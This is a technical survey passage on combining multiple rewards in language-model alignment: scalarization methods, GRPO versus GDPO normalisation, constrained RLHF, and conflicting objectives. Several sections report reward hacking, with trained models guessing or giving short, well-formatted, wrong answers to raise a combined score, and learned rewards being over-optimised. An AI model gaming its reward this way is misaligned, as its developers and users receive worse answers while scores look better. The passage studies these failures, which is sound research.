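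*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* gives two reasons why models that take the user's weights as an input cover the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness poorly. The first is an "Optimization Gap", where conflicting gradients make behaviour fragmented across preferences. The second is a "Geometric Gap", where linear scalarization misses non-convex regions of the Pareto front. Addressing only one of the two was not enough in this setting.

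The average rewards that all stochastic policies can achieve form a convex set, so they have no geometric gap. A gap could still exist among the policies that a particular network can represent, or among the scores of single answers. Widely spaced weights can also leave what looks like a gap. In the table above, weights spaced 0.1 apart give no probabilities between 12% and 50% at β = 0.1, although each probability in that range can be reached with some weight.

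A convex-looking plot is weak evidence that the full front is convex if weighted sums produced the points. A sweep that maximises each sum exactly finds only supported points, so its results look convex even if the full front has a non-convex region.

If a weighted sum misses a trade-off between average rewards, mixing policies is a simple remedy. For any unsupported outcome, some mixture of supported policies does better on every objective. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, with M objectives, a mixture of at most M deterministic policies is enough to optimise any score that improves whenever one objective does. A developer with one very helpful model and one very cautious model could therefore get intermediate averages without further training by sending each prompt to one of them at random, although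 each answer would still strongly favour one objective over the other.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

The standard alternative for reaching unsupported points is Tchebycheff scalarization. It measures how far each objective falls short of its own best value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result:

minimise max over m of w_m (V_m* + ι − V_m(π))

V_m* is the highest value that objective m can reach when training ignores the others, and ι is a small positive constant. On a plot of two objectives, outcomes with equal scores form a right angle instead of a straight line, so the best-scoring outcome can lie in a dent in the frontier.

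We again assume that the model must always give the same completion, and we ignore the tiny constant ι. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both the full answer and the refusal, and 0.3 for the partial answer. The partial answer has the lowest value, so it is chosen. The same is true for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the positive weights vary, the minimisers include every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or stochastic. Some minimisers may be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy is better on every objective, but one may be better on some and equal on the rest. If the minimiser is unique, it is Pareto optimal. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a small multiple of the summed shortfalls, which breaks ties in favour of the better policy.

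Grand-Clément shows that maximising the unweighted minimum of the objectives can miss much of the front. In one example, the front runs from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2), but this method gives only outcomes with a first value of 1.

Stochastic policies change what the method selects. If the model gives the full answer with probability p and refuses otherwise, the weighted shortfalls are w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p. The method minimizes the larger of the two, which is smallest when they are equal, at p = w. A weight of 0.4 gives a 40% chance of the full answer and a weight of 0.6 gives 60%, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced outcomes. Qiu and colleagues regard this control as the main advantage over linear scalarization when policies are stochastic, since both methods can then reach the whole front.

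However, the partial answer again does worse than the mixture, because at equal weights its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.25 for the mixture. To favour balanced answers, the developer has to apply the formula to each completion's rewards and then average the results.

Tchebycheff scalarization is also harder to optimise than a weighted sum. It requires an estimate of V_m*, the best value of each objective, and the gradient changes abruptly whenever a different objective becomes the worst. Qiu and colleagues add a second set of weights that shifts towards the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls, so the policy trains on a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. They use auxiliary policies to estimate each V_m*.

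Their guarantees apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, and the guarantee of covering the front also assumes that training finds a true minimiser. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a weighted Tchebycheff method for non-convex objectives and prove a weaker guarantee, that their algorithm finds approximately Pareto-stationary points. At a Pareto-stationary point, no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once, to first order. In a non-convex problem, such a point can be far from the Pareto front.

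## Reward scale and normalisation

The weights in s determine which policy has the highest expected score, but only partly determine how much each reward affects a training step. Training uses differences in score between completions to the same prompt, so a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies among those completions. Since January 2026, researchers have disagreed over whether GRPO should normalise each reward separately or normalise their sum.

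### Effective weights

For one prompt, write σ_m for the standard deviation of reward r_m within the group of completions, and z_m for a completion's standardised reward, (r_m − r̄_m)/σ_m. A completion's lead over the group's average score is then

s − s̄ = w_1σ_1 z_1 + … + w_Mσ_M z_M

Every z_m has the same spread, so the product w_mσ_m, the effective weight, measures how much reward m counts on this prompt. The reward's contribution to the policy gradient has length at most w_mσ_m times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π over the group. If all the completions get the same r_m, σ_m is zero and the reward contributes nothing, however large w_m is.

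Suppose a developer gives correctness and style weights of 0.5 each, and four completions score as follows.

| Completion | Correctness | Style | s | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.90 |

The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, so correctness has ten times the effective weight of style. The gap is wider still in the variance of the score, which is

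Var(s) = the sum over m of w_m²σ_m² + 2 × the sum over pairs m < k of w_m w_k Cov(r_m, r_k)

Here the covariance is zero, correctness supplies 0.0625 of the variance and style 0.000625, or 1% of the total. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with three rewards in which one accounts for 91% of the variance, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two. (Covariances with s also help predict which objectives will decline during training, a separate matter from scale.)

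The effective weight of each reward changes from prompt to prompt, even when the assigned weights are fixed. If all four completions to an easier question are correct, they all receive the same correctness reward, so style accounts for 100% of the variance in the total reward, compared with 1% on the harder question.

### Normalising the sum

GRPO divides s − s̄ by σ_s, the square root of Var(s). This leaves the ratio of effective weights within a group at ten to one, but it changes how much each prompt counts. On the easier question, the scores differ by only 0.05, but after the division the advantages are −1 and +1, about as large as those in the table.

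The same stretching can cancel the effect of a small weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a hard prompt, where no completion is correct, a secondary pass-or-fail reward produces the same advantages at any positive weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tests this directly on language-model agents with an extra reward at every step. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to the size of the largest advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. Stretching small differences also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum variance of the normalised gradient estimate grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward.

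Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, drew attention to another effect. Take two completions and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and add the rewards. If one completion earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the summed scores are (0, 1), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, +1). If the second completion earns both rewards, the scores are (0, 2), with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the advantages are again (−1, +1). Satisfying both rewards earns no more than satisfying one. There are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order, but only two possible results: a tie, or −1 and +1. (Liu and colleagues use the version of the standard deviation that gives ±0.71 here.)

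The ranking within each group is still right, but the information that the second pair differs by more than the first is lost. This matters when the trainer adds up gradients over many prompts. In larger groups, completions with equal totals also get equal advantages, whichever rewards they earned. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the same for continuous rewards in *BalCapRL* and treat it as a defect. Whether it is a defect is debatable, because a developer who chooses the weights has decided that equal totals are equally good.

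Negative correlation between rewards makes GRPO more sensitive to scoring errors. When completions that do well on one reward tend to do badly on another, the covariance term is negative, so σ_s shrinks and every advantage in the group grows. In the earlier coding example, tests passed and brevity have a correlation of −0.87. With equal weights, σ_s is 0.065, compared with 0.18 if the rewards were uncorrelated. Suppose an unreliable test lets program D pass three tests out of ten instead of two. Its advantage moves from −0.58 to 0, whereas with uncorrelated rewards the same error would move it by about 0.2 at most.

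### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the variant mentioned earlier, is short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Liu and colleagues developed it mainly at Nvidia. It starts from the weighted sum of the standardised rewards:

A = w_1 z_1 + … + w_M z_M

It then subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Each z_m averages zero within its group, so the batch mean is already zero and this step only divides every advantage by the same number. This division keeps the update size stable as the number of rewards grows. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed separate normalisation, after finding that GRPO's advantages give more weight to rewards with high variance.

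In the two-completion case, a group now has advantages of (−1, +1) before the batch step if one completion wins on one reward and ties on the other, and (−2, +2) if one completion wins on both. If these two groups make up the whole batch, its standard deviation is 1.58 and the final advantages are ±0.63 and ±1.26, so satisfying both rewards counts twice as much as satisfying one.

GDPO can give the same advantage to completions that earn different rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two completions earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The standardised values are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) for the first reward and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for the second. With equal weights, all three advantages are therefore zero, as under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues expect them to be non-zero.

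A simpler remedy would be to omit the division by σ_s, which gives (−0.5, +0.5) and (−1, +1) in the two cases. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below GRPO's 30.2%, and no response had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training. Reward scale is another possible cause. The correctness reward again had six times the range of the format reward, so prompts whose responses differed only in format would have added little to the gradient.

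Their main experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calls, maths and code. The tool-calling results are averages over five runs of 100 steps each. In the maths task, a completion received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a set of US competition problems.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second goal, GRPO | Second goal, GDPO |
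|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |

On easier maths tests the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. All three models scored higher on AIME before this training than after it with either method (the 7B model scored 55.4% before), although most of their earlier answers exceeded the length limit. GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but did not eliminate the loss.

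In training the 1.5B maths model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, faster under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO started to decline again and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both measures. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of collapsed reward combinations from the other effects of dividing by σ_s.

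For code, they trained DeepSeek-R1 7B on 24,000 problems. With rewards for tests passed and length, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on the CodeContests benchmark from 63.2% to 65.8%, with nearly the same share of overlong answers. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, models trained with either method passed 65.6% of tests, but GDPO cut the error rate from 3.9% to 2.5% and the share of overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8%.

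Normalising each reward separately did not make the weights reliable controls. When Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7B model changed by less than 1.5 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit.

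### A different objective

GDPO also changes what the model learns to prefer. In the correctness and style example, its advantages before the batch step are 0, 1, −1 and 0. Completion 1, which is correct, now ties with completion 4, which is wrong but scores 0.1 higher on style, even though their weighted scores are 0.80 and 0.35. The tie would remain if the style scores were 0.600 and 0.601, because standardising removes the size of the difference.

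For a single prompt, GDPO's advantage is a weighted sum of the raw rewards with weights w_m/σ_m, minus a constant. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in one of a completion's rewards changes its advantage in proportion to w_m/σ_m, apart from a factor that depends on the group's size and the completion's standing in it. A reward with little spread therefore has as much influence under GDPO as any other with the same weight, whereas it would have little under the plain sum. Any noise in that reward is scaled up with it. The trade-off between two rewards depends on their spreads in each group, so it shifts as the model learns. GRPO doesn't follow the gradient of V exactly either, since it changes how much each prompt counts, but on any one prompt it still ranks completions by s.

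For pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, GDPO's objective has an exact form. If completions to prompt x pass reward m with probability p_m, then σ_m = √(p_m(1 − p_m)), and the gradient of p_m divided by σ_m is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p_m. Up to the common batch factor, GDPO therefore raises the average over prompts of

w_1 · 2 arcsin √p_1 + … + w_M · 2 arcsin √p_M

instead of w_1 p_1 + … + w_M p_M. On this scale, raising a pass rate from 45% to 55% is worth 0.20 and raising one from 90% to 100% is worth 0.64. In V the two improvements are worth the same. GDPO puts extra emphasis on the last few failures of a reward that the model has almost mastered, and also on the first few successes of one that it almost always fails.

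Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object to the emphasis on nearly mastered rewards. They keep the separate normalisation but multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average as a share of its range, so a format reward that averages 0.95 loses most of its weight when γ is near 1. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and they instead train a policy for each reward and mix the policies. The formula supports their objection, because with the weights w_m/σ_m, a gain on one reward can still make up for a loss on another.

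### Evidence from later comparisons

Other researchers have since used GDPO as a baseline, usually to test a method of their own. The table gives accuracy or pass rate in per cent, except for Liang and colleagues' score, which also counts correct format.

| Study | Task and model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
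| Liang and colleagues | Science questions, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Science questions, Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths with a length reward, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Maths with a length reward, Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 |

GDPO often performs as well or slightly better. Two further studies support separate normalisation. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by 2% on average. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a small model kept its peak accuracy with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then gradually declined without it.

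The drop to 13.4% is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without the batch step, which reached 38.8%, almost the same as the normalised sum. The batch step only rescales the update, so the most likely cause of the drop is an update size that didn't suit the model. On tool calls with the 7B model, the pattern reversed, and the version without the batch step fell to 44.3%.

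Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, replaces each weight in GDPO's sum by w_mσ_m divided by the total of these products. The σ_m then cancels, which leaves

A = (s − s̄) / (w_1σ_1 + … + w_Mσ_M)

This is still the ordinary weighted sum, but with a denominator that negative correlation between the rewards cannot reduce. In the coding example, the denominator rises from 0.065 to 0.26, and program B's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.44. Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps s − s̄ and divides it by the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. On the easier question, where only style varies, the advantages would be ±0.025 instead of ±1, so a reward with a small weight has a small effect.

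DVAO and CorrGRPO both beat GDPO in their inventors' tests. DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy on maths with a 4B model, and CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% on code with a 7B model. Much of the benefit that Liu and colleagues sought may therefore be available without changing the trade-off between rewards. However, the rankings don't hold reliably from one test to another. In Wang and colleagues' test, which used two or three training seeds per method, DVAO reached 40.0%, below GDPO, while their own method reached 49.9%. DVAO's answers were also longer than GDPO's, averaging 856 tokens compared with 487.

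None of this rescaling gives priority to the reward that matters most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of failed training runs, lists four attempts with GDPO variants, none of which beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. The first failure is attributed in the logs to diluting correctness among five separately normalised rewards, but another run ran out of memory, so the evidence is weak. Li, Woo and colleagues ran a more controlled test, adding a reward for answers under 200 tokens to a correctness reward on maths problems. With correctness alone, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 63% of problems within four attempts. Adding the brevity reward cut this to 22%, whether they normalised the sum or each reward separately. The average answer shrank to 9 tokens in both cases.

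## Compensation between rewards and exploitation of imperfect ones

In a weighted sum, a gain on one reward can make up for a loss on another, at a rate set by the ratio of their weights. This rate is the same whether the falling reward is high or already disastrously low. Rescaling the rewards does not prevent this compensation.

### The missing floor

Suppose a user asks about a dangerous procedure. A harmful answer scores 6 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, while a safe and adequate answer scores 2 and 1. Learned rewards can take such values because the Bradley-Terry model sets no upper or lower limit. The last column gives the lead in helpfulness that would exactly offset the harmful answer's 3-point safety deficit.

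| Weight on safety | s, harmful answer | s, safe answer | Break-even lead in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 27 |

The harmful answer leads by 4 on helpfulness, so it wins at a safety weight of 0.5 and loses at 0.7. On another prompt, the harmful answer scores 10 on helpfulness and leads by 8, so it wins even at 0.7. A higher safety weight increases the helpfulness lead a harmful answer needs to win, but if helpfulness has no upper limit, no finite weight rules out every harmful answer.

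Bounded rewards can prevent compensation. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and safety is pass or fail, any safety weight above the helpfulness weight ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. Mistral's reward of 0.9 for a correct answer works this way. If safety is graded, the safety weight must be so large that tiny differences in safety outweigh everything else, and training then favours a refusal whenever it scores slightly safer than a useful answer.

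### The cheapest reward to raise

A gain in s counts the same whichever reward supplies it, so training tends to raise the rewards that are easiest to raise. Li, Woo and colleagues analyse this with a model of the brevity experiment described above. In its simplest case, a quick guess always earns the brevity reward and never the correctness reward, while a worked solution is never brief and is correct with probability ρ. With weight w_1 on correctness and w_2 on brevity, the guess has an expected score of w_2 and the worked solution has an expected score of ρw_1. The guess therefore has the higher expected score whenever ρ is below w_2/w_1. The condition stays the same if some answers of each kind earn both rewards.

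With equal weights, guessing has a higher expected score than writing a worked solution on every problem that the model might get wrong. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this is true only of problems that the model solves less than one time in nine. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, an idealised version of GRPO without sampling noise ends up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly writing worked solutions. The optimiser is working correctly in this case, because guessing maximises the expected score.

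In their experiments, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 helped little on the brevity task. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 21% of problems within four attempts, about the same as with equal weights and far below the 63% it reached with correctness alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 20%, compared with 14% with equal weights and 48% with correctness alone. They also tried a deliberately flawed second reward for negative final answers, which only about 5% of the problems have. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model still solved 62% of problems but the smaller one solved only 4%, so weights that are safe for one model can fail for another.

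Their remedy gives credit for the secondary reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct one 0.5, and a correct and brief one 1. The larger model then solved 58% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. They acknowledge that this works only if one reward clearly deserves priority.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan et al., 2026) reports a similar shift in Qwen3 4B, trained on maths with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had started to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Over the whole of training, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 26.0% to 6.8% on AIME. *What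 Broke & Why* also mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues argue that fixed weights trap the model in a poor local optimum. Their method shifts weight towards rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving, and it reached 86.6% on MATH-500 and 32.0% on AIME. However, its answers met the format and length requirements less often than with fixed weights. Across their three maths benchmarks, the plain average of accuracy, format and length was 66.8 with this method and 75.4 with fixed weights. Fixed weights therefore did better on roughly the objective that equal weights define. A poor choice of weights explains much of the lost accuracy, whether or not the model was also stuck in a local optimum.

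### Rewards outside their useful range

Learned rewards, unlike brevity and format rewards, are inaccurate measures of their targets. If each reward is the true quality plus an error, r_m = q_m + e_m, then s contains the weighted sum of the errors, and the completions with the highest scores tend to have large errors in their favour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a learned reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less.

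A reward is useful only over a certain range, and that range can depend on the other rewards. For example, a reward for detail may stop being a good guide once the model starts inventing details. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such combinations of rewards.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. A separate evaluation score combined three measures of text overlap with three of variety. They chose these measures because optimising either reward too far could lower the score, so the score does not represent human judgement.

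When a model was trained on either reward alone, with five runs for each, the evaluation score rose and then fell. A surface fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate turning points. No run had reached that peak, so its location depends on the fit. Still, training towards the peak's values gave better evaluation scores than training towards the separate turning points.

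Their most successful method set targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. It beat a weighted sum whose weights they had picked from ten trial runs. Targets 10% lower made the evaluation score level off too early, and targets 10% higher pushed the rewards past their useful range. When they trained for three times as long, the target method was more stable than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run. However, finding the targets requires some access to the true evaluation, which for a deployed assistant would mean repeated human ratings.

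### Constraints as adjustable weights

A developer who wants a floor can impose one directly, by maximising one objective subject to minimum levels b_m of the others:

maximise V_1(θ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), subject to V_m(θ) ≥ b_m for m = 2, …, M

The standard way to solve this is to give each constraint a multiplier λ_m ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = V_1(θ) + λ_2 (V_2(θ) − b_2) + … + λ_M (V_M(θ) − b_M) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

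Training changes θ to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. With step size α, the multiplier update is

λ_m ← max(0, λ_m − α (V_m(θ) − b_m))

so λ_m grows while objective m is below its floor and shrinks while it is above. At any one moment the multipliers are just numbers, and the terms λ_m b_m don't depend on the policy. The policy update is therefore ordinary training on the score r_1 + λ_2 r_2 + … + λ_M r_M. Constrained RLHF is linear scalarization with weights that training adjusts until the floors hold.

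The method of Moskovitz and colleagues holds each reward at a target instead of above a minimum, so its multipliers can also become negative. If a reward overshoots its target, training then pushes it back down.

These floors apply to averages. If the model in the earlier example gives the harmful answer with probability p and the safe one otherwise, its average safety is 1 − 3p. A floor of 0 therefore permits p up to one third, and without a KL penalty the best policy sets p to one third, because the harmful answer is more helpful. Very safe answers to innocent prompts can also offset harmful answers to risky ones. A pass-or-fail safety reward is easier to interpret, since a floor of 0.99 means at most 1% of answers fail. A learned reward has no natural zero, so the developer has to look at actual answers to find out what a given floor permits.

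### Oscillation and the last iterate

In this example, with a floor of 0, the right multiplier is 4/3, where both answers have the same score. The best policy always gives the harmful answer when the multiplier is just below 4/3, and always gives the safe one when it is just above. The multiplier keeps rising while average safety is below the floor, so it is too high by the time average safety is back at the floor. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats.

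Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a product of two variables. In its simplest form, x tries to raise xy and y tries to lower it:

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx, computed at the same time

The solution is x = y = 0, but every step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. Because the points circle the solution, their average can be close to it even when no single point is. Standard theory guarantees convergence only for this average, but developers normally deploy the last model.

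Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the multipliers and the rewards swing widely throughout training, and warn that averaging over runs can hide this. They keep each multiplier within fixed bounds to make the updates more stable.

Li, Ju and Shroff use optimistic updates, which anticipate the other side's next move. Each iteration makes a provisional update of the policy and the multipliers. It then goes back to the starting point and updates the policy using the provisional multipliers, and the multipliers using the provisional policy. If the algorithm can choose any policy and computes each update exactly, they prove that

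KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ‖λ* − λ_t‖² ≤ C ρ^(t−1), with 0 < ρ < 1

where π* and λ* are the solution, π_t and λ_t are the policy and multipliers at iteration t, and C is a constant. The last policy therefore converges to the best one, and the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration.

The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and that some policy exceeds every floor. In the example, this excludes a floor of 1, which a policy can meet by never giving the harmful answer but cannot exceed. The reference model must also give every completion at least some minimum positive probability. A softmax model does this, but the minimum is extremely small because there are so many possible completions.

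The result is weaker for a neural network, where the last policy approaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the errors in the updates. The proof also requires that log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, that every policy along the way keeps the minimum probability, and that each update in θ is close to the exact one. Updates in θ would match those in policy space exactly if the model had a separate logit for every completion, but no language model does.

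Their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model also departs from the theorem because it uses PPO for the policy and applies the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard method unstable, so the optimistic version's better results are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare when well tuned.

### Protecting the worst-off

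A developer may not know which objective to maximise and which to constrain. One alternative is to maximise the smallest of V_1 to V_M, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss on the worst objective. The rewards can also stand for groups of users, in which case a weighted sum would let a large gain for one group pay for a loss to another. (Tchebycheff scalarization similarly protects the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from its own best value.)

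Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, treat the sum and the minimum as two ends of a scale:

(w_1 V_1^p + … + w_M V_M^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The weighted power mean with exponent p equals the weighted sum at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p goes to −∞. Suppose one policy scores 0.8 and 0.1 on two objectives, and another scores 0.4 on both. With equal weights, the uneven policy ranks higher at p = 1 (0.45 against 0.40), but lower at p = 0.5 (0.37 against 0.40) and under the minimum (0.1 against 0.4).

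Their method optimises such a formula through a series of weighted sums. The developer chooses a target set, such as all outcomes in which every objective is at least c. The method finds the point in this set closest to the current average outcome and uses the direction towards it as the next weights. For example, if c is 0.5 and the two objectives currently average 0.3 and 0.1, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the next weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The method then finds the best policy for those weights, adds its outcome to the average, and repeats. If groups of users have different target sets, it can aim for the outcomes that all the sets share.

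The idea comes from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) explains that if a convex target set is reachable, a player who keeps steering the average payoff towards it in this way can reduce its distance from the set in proportion to 1/√T, where T here is the number of rounds.

The theoretical version of the method returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. This protects the worst average, but a single user may still get an answer from a policy that does poorly on one objective. The practical version averages the weights and combines models already trained on the separate rewards, so changing the weights or p requires almost no further training.

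Xiong and Singh compared this version with max-min RLHF, an earlier method for protecting the worst-off, and judged each by the lower of two average rewards. Their version scored higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14) but slightly lower for harmlessness and humour (1.10 against 1.15), although they describe their results as better overall.

Maximising the minimum gives up gains that most people would accept. If one group's objective cannot rise above 0.4, a policy that raises everyone else from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers that group to 0.39 counts as worse. The method also compares levels across rewards, so adding a constant to one reward can change which objective is lowest, though it would not change the best policy under a weighted sum. The formula with p below 1 requires non-negative values. If the lowest reward is flawed, all the optimisation pressure goes to it.

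Taking the minimum of the rewards for each completion does not prevent exploitation either. Li, Woo and colleagues tried this with correctness and brevity, so that only answers that were both correct and brief received a reward. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers again shrank to 9 tokens, and it solved 22% of problems, probably because lucky guesses were the easiest way to be both brief and correct.

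## What it means for objectives to conflict

When Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded brevity as well as correctness, their models became much worse at maths, although a model could in principle earn both rewards by giving the right answer in a few words. Whether the two rewards conflict depends on the definition, because researchers use the word "conflict" for three different relations between objectives.

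### Three definitions

Two objectives are in Pareto conflict if no available policy maximizes both, which means the Pareto front has more than one point. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict if the model can only answer a risky question fully or refuse. Correctness and brevity don't conflict if every problem has a short correct answer, because a policy that always gives that answer is best on both. Pareto conflict depends only on the rewards and the available policies, so it doesn't change during training.

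Gradient conflict depends on the current parameters. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define it as an angle of more than 90 degrees between the gradients of two tasks, which is equivalent to a negative inner product:

⟨∇V_1(θ), ∇V_2(θ)⟩ < 0

A small gradient step on either objective alone then lowers the other. A step of size α on the weighted sum of both changes V_1 by approximately

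α (w_1 ‖∇V_1‖² + w_2 ⟨∇V_1, ∇V_2⟩)

The first term is positive, so a conflict slows the first objective's improvement but lowers that objective only if the second term is larger in magnitude. Yu and colleagues consider conflicting gradients harmless on their own, since their average is still the right direction for improving the tasks' combined performance. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the landscape curves sharply. A step then improves the task with the larger gradient less than the first-order estimate implies, and harms the other task more.

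The third definition concerns the completions that the model currently writes. Objective m conflicts with the training score if

Cov(r_m, s) < 0

over the policy's completions to the same prompt, which means that completions with high scores tend to have low r_m. Since r_m is itself part of s, the sign depends on the weights as well as on the rewards.

In some training methods, objectives can also conflict on a single completion. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that discards a completion if its advantage is positive on one reward and negative on another. In the coding example, this would remove program A, which is above average on tests and below average on brevity, and program D, which is the reverse. The covariance between two rewards is the average product of the two rewards' deviations from their averages, so it is negative when the negative products from completions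 like A and D outweigh the positive products from other completions.

Whether a completion counts as conflicting depends on the others in its group. When Xu and colleagues kept the completions fixed and enlarged the groups from 4 to 64, the label changed for 16% of them with two rewards and 27% with three. Pareto dominance between two completions doesn't depend on the group, so program B dominates C whatever else the model samples.

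### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang prove that the covariance with s determines how an objective changes in a small, idealised training step. For a single prompt, the step goes from the current policy π to the policy π⁺ that maximises

E[s(y)] − (1/η) KL(π⁺ ‖ π)

where the average is over completions from π⁺. The KL term keeps the step short, because it measures the distance from the current policy instead of from a fixed reference model. A smaller η gives a shorter step. Mathematically, this is the same problem as training with a KL penalty, with π in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so the solution has the same form:

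π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z, with Z = E[exp(η s(y))]

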